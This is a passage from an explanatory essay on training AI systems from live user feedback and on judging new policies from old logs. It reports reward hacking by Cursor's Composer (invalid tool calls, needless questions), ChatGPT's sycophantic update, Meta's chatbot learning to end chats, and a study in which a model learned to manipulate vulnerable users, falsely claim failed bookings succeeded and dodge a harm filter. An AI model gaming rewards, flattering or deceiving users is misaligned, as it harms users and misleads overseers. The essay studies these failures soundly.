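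The researchers then used the data to train an improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, testing several methods on a version with three billion parameters. When they trained it to imitate users' messages, the share of its replies that the reward model scored as good fell from 83% to 79%. A better method used the reward model to label every logged reply as good or bad, then trained the chatbot to make the good replies more probable. For the bad replies, it used Cringe loss, which makes each word less probable relative to another word that the chatbot might plausibly have used.

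For the full-size model, they repeated this over three rounds and discarded supposedly good examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. But this comparison used only conversations the researchers deemed safe, so it provides little evidence about how the new model handles abuse.

Their tests on the smaller version did cover abuse, and better ratings did not make that model safer. In the most hostile conversations, an updated safety classifier judged 64.2% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 59.8% after training on the good and bad labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model encoded many qualities besides safety, and that some replies it labeled good were still unsafe. Training on direct examples of changing the subject only in unsafe conversations raised the share to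 99.6%, though the same classifier had selected the unsafe examples used in training.

### Careless clicks

Participants can spoil the data without meaning any harm. GeoSpot Infinity is a website that guesses where a photograph was taken. In *Can You Infinitely Learn with Online RL?*, the site's developer, Dantuluri, describes an attempt to improve the guesses using clicks from users. An existing model called GeoCLIP proposed ten locations for each photograph, and a small neural network learned to rank them. Users saw the ranked list and picked the location they thought was closest. The reward depended on where the chosen location appeared in the list, so a click on the first guess counted as a success.

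Over 65% of users clicked the first guess whether or not it was accurate. After a few days of training, the policy's first guess was off by 2,878 km on average, 17% worse than the 2,464 km of its baseline, GeoCLIP. The best of GeoCLIP's ten guesses was only 1,276 km off, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

A simple model shows how such clicks hide the useful signal. Suppose that 65% of users always click the first guess and the other 35% always click the best one. If the first guess is the best 10% of the time, users click it 68.5% of the time, and this click rate is the policy's reward. A policy that puts the best guess first 30% of the time is three times as accurate, but its reward is only 75.5%. Detecting this improvement takes about 11 times as many clicks as it would if all users clicked the best guess.

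GeoSpot's policy got worse, whereas weak evidence alone would have left it roughly where it started. This probably happened because training kept responding to noise, and random changes to a good ranking tend to damage it. The project used a KL penalty, and the measured divergence stayed below 0.01, but the penalty compared the policy with a slowly updated copy of itself. It therefore limited how fast the policy could drift, not how far it could move from GeoCLIP over many updates.

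This was one developer's quick project, and Dantuluri does not report the number of users, so part of the 17% may be chance. The same cause is still easy to recognize in other systems. Dantuluri later switched to DPO, with the clicked location as the winner and the locations ranked below it as losers. A careless click on the first guess then counts as a preference for it over all nine others. Showing the locations in random order would help more than switching to DPO, since careless clicks would fall equally on good and bad guesses. Dantuluri also asks what would happen to Cursor's Tab model if programmers accepted every suggestion. Under the simplified reward described earlier, the model would learn to show every suggestion.

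Paying people does not remove the problem. Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI's labelers, mixed in test questions with known answers to catch inattentive ones. It made these questions from the original model's outputs. Labelers could not tell them from real questions at first, but the difference became noticeable as training changed the policy's writing. A labeler could then pass the tests and hurry through everything else. An earlier version of the task asked for scores from 1 to 10, but the meaning of the scores drifted because labelers adjusted to the current policy's outputs.

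### Reward hacking on live traffic

A policy can also get high rewards from careful, honest participants without serving them well. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure, for example by exploiting a gap in the scoring rules. Jackson and colleagues describe two examples from Composer, Cursor's coding agent.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's software originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then scores −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Training never penalizes invalid calls, because those examples are discarded, so invalid calls take up some of the probability that genuine attempts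 lose. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

The other hack is harder to recognize because it resembles good behavior. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward was flawed and never reversed the incentive to ask. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

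Cursor's Tab model also earns zero for doing nothing, and there the rule works as intended because silence takes none of the programmer's time. In the other product, the same reward was a loophole because a needless question interrupts the work and requires an answer.

Common measures of success can miss this kind of evasion. In live tests of updates to Composer 1.5, Cursor reported that the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. A model that edits only when success is nearly certain could do well on both measures while leaving much of the work undone.

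### How well users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk on live traffic, because the software can go wrong in more places, but argue that it is also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to finish their work and will object if the model does not help, so each hack "becomes a bug report".

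Simulations miss some faults. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. Live use shows how the model behaves under real conditions, which simulations only approximate.

Yet engineers can also catch hacks in simulations if they look at more than the score. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how, during simulated training, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team was monitoring the model's behavior and added rewards to correct such habits. Monitoring also caught the needless questions on live traffic, and engineers could track the same drop in edits in a simulation.

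Cursor's argument works when users notice a failure and respond to it, and the software keeps their response. When a tool call was broken, users could presumably see that Composer had not done the task, but the software discarded the example. BlenderBot's users reported only a small fraction of its inappropriate replies, and most of GeoSpot's users did not check the guess they clicked.

Longer tasks make some faults harder to notice. Cursor explains in its account of the later Composer 2.5 that one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls barely affects the final reward. Its engineers therefore added a written hint at the point of the error and trained the model on that step alone. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages from the user, and they see this as an advantage because the user will judge a complete result. But a user who sees only the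 result is unlikely to notice a bad step that did not spoil it.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. Both of Composer's hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users want. Cursor does not describe users exposing either hack, and users are even less likely to complain about a harmful reply that they like.

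## Why can a policy harm people who say they like it?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT that test users had liked, and withdrew it within days. It was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

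### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update combined changes involving memory, fresher data and user feedback, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

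OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how an added signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 less than a candid one on the main reward and 1 point more on votes. If votes have a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores 0.1 higher overall. If the weight is 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher, so training makes flattery more likely.

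In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed OpenAI's decision to release the update. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a candidate called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

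The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of that team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees recalled that the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model behaved slightly off.

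OpenAI's release process had no formal test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but HH's faults appeared with ordinary users. Without a test to settle the matter, managers trusted the good numbers over a few experts' unease.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a *rollback*, withdrawing the deployed version and restoring an earlier one, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's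 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure involved many people.

A rollback can restore a version that has the same problem. The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was reportedly sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not go further back because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

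OpenAI promised to let behavior and personality problems block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, run a trial phase for users who volunteer, and publish the known limitations of each update. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how to measure it.

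The episode does not explain every tragedy linked to ChatGPT. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was public for only a few days, and the reporting does not tie these cases to it. For example, a teenager who died in April had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before HH's release. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026. Eight states filed suits in October, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes as coordinated and partly identical in wording. The suits contain only accusations so far, though courts may eventually learn more.

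### Approval and benefit

Experiments confirm that people can prefer the reply that serves them worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, which Cheng and colleagues had already described in a 2025 preprint, 800 people each talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic chatbot or one that did not simply take the user's side.

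After the conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings or return visits would choose the sycophantic one. The experiment measured intentions right after one conversation, so it can't show how many people later failed to apologize. But because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot, the chatbot must have caused the difference in attitude.

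Records from a real product fit this result. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs or hand over personal judgments and decisions. False beliefs were the most common problem, and their severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among the more than 500,000 user-rated conversations the researchers examined next, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

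Approval differed between users who noticed the harm and users who did not. It was above average when the text suggested that a user had adopted a false belief. It was far below average when users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, and many of those users voiced regret in the same conversation. Users can only report harm they have recognized by the time they vote. Few users vote, and because the data are observational, nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer to an AI system.

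Meta has tested training its chatbot partly on user approval. Users can put a heart on a message, and do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on one million examples to predict hearts, then added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave the score a weight of 0.1 in one policy and 0.3 in another, and compared both with an otherwise identical policy without the heart score in a live A/B test of at least a million prompts each.

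| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column shows reward hacking. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, so the policy learned to end chats. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user who was still typing. Both trained policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The predicted-heart reward also penalized justified refusals, because people seldom reward a refusal.

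The 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The other 99.87% of replies drew no heart, and the rate doesn't measure whether they got better or worse. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Sharma and colleagues found that relationships were also among the subjects with the most risk to users' judgment.

A later account of chatbots in production, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), concludes that models of user reactions are unsuitable as direct targets for online reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, which taught the model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. They also voted at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The developers kept the models' predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, which limits how far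 a policy can exploit them.

### Learning which users to manipulate

A policy that treats most people well and exploits a few would be much harder to notice than one that flatters everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on votes can produce such a policy.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round the model talked to simulated users, and training made its best-rated replies more likely and its worst-rated ones less likely. The researchers built four kinds of conversation:

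- In therapy talk, a user wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved of replies that supported the plan.
- In booking help, the model tried to buy a ticket with a tool that failed. The user could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- In advice on actions, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. If the user did it, the simulation made the experience pleasant and later ratings rose.
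- In political questions, the user's wording revealed an opinion and the user liked agreement.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four cases. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed to have made bookings that had failed, left out the dangers of harmful actions, and agreed with extreme political views.

Few real people would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a small minority of users who did. Each user had a background description that hinted at whether they were gullible and dependent or independent-minded. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the vulnerable users were not described as gullible.

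Suppose that encouraging a harmful plan earns a reward of +1 from 2% of users and −1 from the rest, and that sound advice earns the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice then earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouraging everyone earns −0.96. A policy that can tell the two groups apart earns 1 by encouraging only the 2%. Once the policy advises most people well, it can raise its reward only by exploiting the vulnerable 2%.

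The obvious remedies did not solve the problem. Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the harmful behavior fell only slightly. Before each round of training, they then had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best everywhere, and some borderline harmful conversations always got through. The filter stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to recognize. For example, it questioned whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

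The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all, because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behavior. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's test scores but left most of its harmful behavior in place, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

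All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose the vulnerable users' preferences. The experiments therefore show how such votes affect training but don't measure how many real people would cast them. Williams and colleagues call the action-advice setup unrealistic. They argue that the main result requires only that a few real users reward harmful replies, and that experimenting on such people would raise ethical problems. A larger model, Gemma-2 27B, also learned harmful behavior. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer contact makes manipulation worse.

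### When the policy cannot see who wants flattery

A policy needs clues about users to target them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what a policy learns when some users want validation but don't reveal it. They used an existing method for training empathetic chatbots, in which the reward is a simulated user's emotional reaction. In the standard version, 24.6% of the simulated users secretly hope the chatbot will clear them of blame. They varied this share from 0 to 50% and kept the rest of the training the same.

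They tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. The writer was at fault in half of the posts. The original model cleared 34% of the at-fault writers of blame, and training with no validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points.

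The model had not become worse at recognizing fault. In signal-detection theory, the standard way to separate judgment from leniency, $H$ is the share of blameless writers whom the model clears and $F$ is the share of at-fault writers whom it clears. With $z$ as the inverse of the normal distribution function,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

$d'$ measures how well the model distinguishes the two groups, and $c$ measures its bias against clearing anyone. The original model's rates, 61% and 34%, give $d' \approx 0.69$ and $c \approx 0.07$. Raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 percentage points lowered $c$ by about 0.46 and left $d'$ the same or slightly higher. If $d'$ stays exactly the same, a shift of that size raises the two rates to about 77% and 52%. The model would then distinguish the groups as well as before but clear about half of the people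 who were in the wrong, up from 34%.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. When at-fault writers asked to be told if they were wrong, training still raised the share of them that the model cleared by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 without the request. When the researchers let the policy see each user's goal during training, it went back to targeting validation-seekers and cleared at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault. Hiding users' traits from a policy therefore changes which users it harms but does not remove the harm.

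These users were simulated too, and the controlled results come mainly from one small model. The researchers also compared six published empathetic chatbots with the models they started from. Five were more likely to tell people who were at fault, and who had asked for honesty, that they were not to blame. But other differences in training could explain this, and one of the researchers' two advance predictions was wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and empathy again showed little change.

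### Rewards that nobody wrote down

OpenAI's engineers had deliberately added thumbs-up votes to the training, so they could reduce the weight on them. Users can also train a model without any developer deciding to use their feedback. People publish the chatbot answers they like, keep the code that works and discard the rest. Developers then gather text from the web, including those answers, to train the next model.

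Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that this amounts to reinforcement learning. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if a user keeps output $y$ for request $x$, and 0 otherwise. A basic reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE changes the policy $\pi_\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

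Discarded outputs contribute nothing because their reward is zero. Apart from a constant factor, the remaining terms are the same as those used to train the model to imitate the kept outputs, so both methods push the model in the same direction. When the data include outputs from older models, the proof needs an extra weight for each of those outputs, based on how likely the current policy is to produce it.

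The effect builds up over generations. Suppose a model gives flattering and candid replies equally often, users keep 60% of the flattering ones and 40% of the candid ones, and each new model exactly imitates the replies users kept from the last. The odds of flattery grow by a factor of 1.5 each generation, so after five generations 88% of replies are flattering. If safety training discourages flattery, it works against this selection, and an engineer who inspects only the official rewards will not find the cause of the flattery.

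Corrêa and colleagues tested the process on planning puzzles, using a program instead of users to check the solutions. On one type of puzzle, a small model went from solving 52 of 1,000 to 154 after five generations. Without selection, it solved only 79, despite far more training data. The experiment shows that selection alone can change a model a great deal. They predicted the conflict with safety training but did not test it.

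Selection also happens when a company chooses among finished models. OpenAI used approval as a reward in training, then picked HH partly because users liked it in an A/B test, so the test was hardly an independent check on the reward.

### Why small tests miss rare harm

Even a test that measured harm directly could miss it. If a harm strikes each person with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no case among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

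$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If no case of a harm appears among $n$ people, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/n$. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. A trial of 1,000 people with no cases therefore can't rule out a harm that affects up to about three people in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 people with no cases, and at that rate, 50,000 of 500 million users would be harmed.

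The rule assumes that the test detects every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that readers of a trial that found no harm ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed people. If a method detects a fraction $s$ of cases, the bound becomes $3/(ns)$. Users of Meta's BlenderBot flagged about 4% of its inappropriate replies. If people reported harm to themselves equally rarely, the sample needed would rise from 30,000 to 750,000. If they gave the harmful conversation a thumbs up, no sample would be large enough to detect the harm.

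The bound also applies only to the group the trial covered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, explains that researchers can calculate the bound separately for subgroups, such as age groups. If only 2% of users are vulnerable, a trial needs 1.5 million users to include 30,000 vulnerable ones.

Many harms also occur without the product, so a trial will find some cases even if the new version is harmless. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to give 1,250 patients a painkiller. Finding no liver problems in that many patients would have suggested a rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases regardless of the drug's safety, so they added comparison groups.

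Chatbots need the same precaution. After replacing GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which at 800 million weekly users would be 560,000 people. Many of them may have been ill anyway. If a new version raised the rate from seven to eight people in 10,000, an A/B test run by the usual conventions would need about 1.2 million people in each group to detect the change. If the background rate were zero, 30,000 people would be enough to rule out the same extra harm of one person in 10,000.

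An average can rise while some people fare much worse. Suppose an update raises the approval rate from 70% to 73% among 98% of users and cuts it to 20% among the other 2%, who are vulnerable. Overall approval rises to 71.9%. These vulnerable users at least object, but those in the simulations by Williams and colleagues approved, so harming them raised the average. Separate results for vulnerable users would help only if the developer could identify them and measured something other than approval.

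Some harm also appears too late for a short test to detect. A user may lose a friend weeks after accepting a chatbot's view of a quarrel, or gradually stop asking anyone else for advice. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which a test of single replies will not reveal. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 participants used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because people who are already lonely may use a chatbot more.

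If heavy use does harm some people, daily return, the measure that favored HH, was misleading for them because it counts growing dependence as success. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that users returning shows the product is useful. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, was less validating, and some users complained that it felt colder. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

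## Can old records show that a new policy is safe to try?

Testing a new policy on people is the surest way to learn how it affects them, but a cautious developer would like to put that off. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how the new policy would perform from data logged under a different one. For example, a company could use a year of conversations with its old chatbot to predict how a new one would perform, and drop a bad candidate before anyone uses it. The prediction is most reliable when the two policies behave similarly and each interaction is short.

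### Reweighting the records

Suppose a chatbot answers a common complaint with reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10% of the time. In 1,000 logged conversations, A satisfied 540 of 900 customers and B satisfied 70 of 100, so the old policy satisfied 61% overall. A new policy would give A 20% of the time and B 80%. The records contain both replies, but in the wrong proportions. *Importance sampling* corrects this by weighting each logged outcome by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the old policy's. Each B counts $0.8/0.1 = 8$ times and each A counts $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$ times, so the estimate for the new policy is

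$$\frac{0.22 \times 540 + 8 \times 70}{1000} \approx 0.68.$$

In general, for $n$ logged interactions with outcomes $R_i$ and $T$ turns each, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\mu$ is the old one, and $a_t$ is the action that the old policy took in situation $s_t$ of that interaction. The estimate is right on average, and it needs no theory of how customers behave.

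The 68% estimate is also noisy because it depends almost entirely on the 100 customers who received B, each of whom counts eight times. Its standard error is about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if 1,000 people had used the new policy. The 1,000 old conversations therefore give an estimate about as precise as 54 new ones would.

### Why long conversations are so hard to evaluate

The mean squared weight is a rough measure of how much information the reweighting loses. It equals 1 when the two policies are identical. In the example it is $0.9 \times 0.22^2 + 0.1 \times 8^2 \approx 6.4$. If a conversation has several independent turns of this kind, the weights multiply, and so do their mean squares, which brings the figure to about 120 million after ten turns.

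The new policy would give reply B at least eight times in about two-thirds of ten-turn conversations. The old policy does this about once in 2.7 million conversations. A log of a million conversations will therefore probably contain no such conversation, and the estimate will be roughly a third of the true value. If the log does include one satisfied customer who received B nine times, that customer adds about 30 to the estimate, even though the true value can't exceed 1.

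Because these estimates are usually too low, a developer who uses them to compare candidate policies will tend to choose one that resembles the old policy, even if a less similar one is better.

Language models make the problem worse because each word fragment is a separate action. If the mean squared weight per fragment were only 1.05, a reply of 200 fragments would have a mean squared weight of about 17,000. Treating the whole reply as one action doesn't help, since its probability is the product of the same factors. Importance sampling is much better suited to policies that choose among a few ready-made options a few times. (For free conversation, developers can have a language model play the user, which raises problems of its own.)

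### What the log has to contain

Reweighting old records works only if the old policy sometimes took each action that the new one would take. If the new policy would give reply C 5% of the time and the old one never gave it, no weight can supply the missing outcomes. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves that the estimate is then either correct or too low on average, as long as no outcome scores below zero. Underestimating satisfaction errs on the safe side. But if a developer scores harm as 1 and no harm as 0, the same gap makes the new policy look safer than it is, because reply C adds nothing to the estimated harm. Developers can check for such gaps by averaging the weights, which should come to about 1. Here they would average 0.95, because 5% of the new policy's behavior is missing from the log.

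Commercial language systems that always show their top-rated output fail this requirement completely. Kreutzer and colleagues cite proofs that learning from the logs of such systems is impossible in general. They see some hope in natural variation, because the same words appear in many different outputs, and researchers have used this to improve machine translation. Otherwise, the developer has to add some randomness to the old policy and record the probability of each choice as it is made. The added randomness may give some people worse outputs, which is a separate problem.

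Logs need extra care if the policy was still learning when they were collected. Such a policy explores less as it becomes more confident, so the weights on its rare actions grow. For example, if its chance of exploring is one divided by the square root of the number of users so far, the 10,000th user has a 1% chance of receiving an exploratory action, and weights can reach 100 or more. Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* that the standard estimates are still right on average, but their errors may no longer follow a bell curve, so the usual confidence intervals can be wrong. Collecting data in batches and keeping the policy fixed during each one avoids this problem within each batch.

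### A lower bound instead of an estimate

An estimate that a new policy would achieve 68% is a poor reason to replace one known to achieve 61% if the new policy's true average could easily be 55%. High-confidence off-policy evaluation, which Thomas and colleagues developed, computes a lower bound on the new policy's true average with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The developer deploys the new policy only if this bound is above the existing policy's performance.

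Standard formulas for such bounds fail because they depend on the largest value a weighted outcome could take. The researchers showed this using 100,000 records from mountain car, a standard simulation of driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Each record had 20 steps, and outcomes were scored from 0 to 1. The average weighted outcome was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. As a result, Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound, could guarantee only that the policy would score above −5,831,000.

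Their solution was to cap the weighted outcomes. If $X_i$ is a weighted outcome and $c$ is the cap, let $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. Capping can only lower the average, so any lower bound on the average of the capped values is also a lower bound on the true average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's average is at least

$$\bar Y \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\sigma^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

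where $\bar Y$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the capped values. A low cap discards real successes, while a high one makes the last term large. The researchers chose the cap using a twentieth of the records and computed the bound on the rest, because the formula requires a cap that does not depend on the records it is applied to. For mountain car, a cap of around 100 worked best and the bound was 0.154. The best of the older formulas gave 0.055.

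In the customer-service example, no weighted outcome can exceed 8, so the cap can be 8. With 1,000 records, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's success rate is 44%, well below the old policy's 61%, so the developer should not deploy the new policy. With 10,000 records showing the same success rates, the bound rises to 62% and the new policy just passes.

Thomas and colleagues also tried the method on advertising, using a simulator that Adobe had built from a large company's website data. Visitors clicked on 0.38% of the old policy's advertisements and 0.43% of the new one's. The method needed 2 million records, each covering 20 choices of advertisement, to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The real site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day and might collect that many records within weeks, but few clinics or schools ever could. The simulator also met all of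 the method's assumptions, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform with real visitors, who might not meet them.

When data are scarce, researchers often settle for approximate bounds. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), for example, describes resampling the existing records many times to see how much the estimate varies. This method needs less data, but a nominal 95% bound may fail more than 5% of the time. Resampling also can't produce records that the log lacks. In the ten-turn example, most of the resampled logs would give similar estimates that are far too low.

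A developer can also build the bound into training. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) presents a method that lets the user choose a minimum performance and an error rate $\delta$. The chance that it returns a policy below that minimum is at most $\delta$. The method can run repeatedly as data accumulate, but the error rate applies to each policy separately. With $\delta = 5\%$, a company that releases 20 such policies could expect up to one to fall below the minimum.

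### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound is on an average, so a policy that exploits only a vulnerable 2% of users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, could easily pass.

The guarantee also assumes that the log includes everything that influenced the old policy's choices. When it doesn't, the result is *hidden confounding*. Suppose half of a clinic's patients were frail, which the doctors could see but did not record. The doctors gave treatment B to 90% of the robust patients and 10% of the frail ones, and treatment A to the rest. The treatments are equally effective, with 80% of robust patients and 40% of frail ones recovering on either. But in the records, 76% of patients given B recovered, compared with only 44% of those given A. Importance sampling therefore predicts that 76% of patients would recover if everyone were given B, when the true figure is 60%. Collecting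 more records of the same kind would make the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

Software can avoid this problem if it chooses each action with a known probability, based only on information that it stores. Thomas and colleagues assume that the actions in their records were chosen this way. Doctors and teachers don't choose this way, and neither do customers when a company lets them pick which model to talk to.

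Old records also can't show how a different group of people will respond, or how the same people will respond after a year with the new policy. The bound is only as meaningful as the outcome recorded in the log. If that outcome is a thumbs up, a high bound means only that the new policy will probably get more of them. An accurate offline estimate of what users preferred would have favored even ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025.

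### Filling gaps with a model

Another way to evaluate a new policy is to train a model on the log to predict the outcome of any action, then average its predictions over the actions the new policy would take. This is much less noisy than importance sampling, but the predictions are generally biased, according to *Offline Policy Evaluation Using the Command Line*, a guide from the machine-learning library Vowpal Wabbit. A working product mostly takes good actions, so the log contains few outcomes of bad ones for the model to learn from.

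*Doubly robust estimation* starts with the model's predictions and uses importance sampling to correct their errors. For a single turn, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a|s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\mu(a_i|s_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)\right],$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted outcome and $r_i$ the recorded one. Suppose the model correctly predicts that reply A satisfies 60% of customers but underrates B at 65%. Its prediction for the new policy is 64%. Among the 100 customers who received B, five more were satisfied than it predicted. Each counts eight times, which adds 40/1000, or four points, and brings the estimate back to 68%. The standard error falls from 6.4 points to about 3.7, because the large weights now multiply only the model's errors. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average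 if either the model or the old policy's recorded probabilities are correct.

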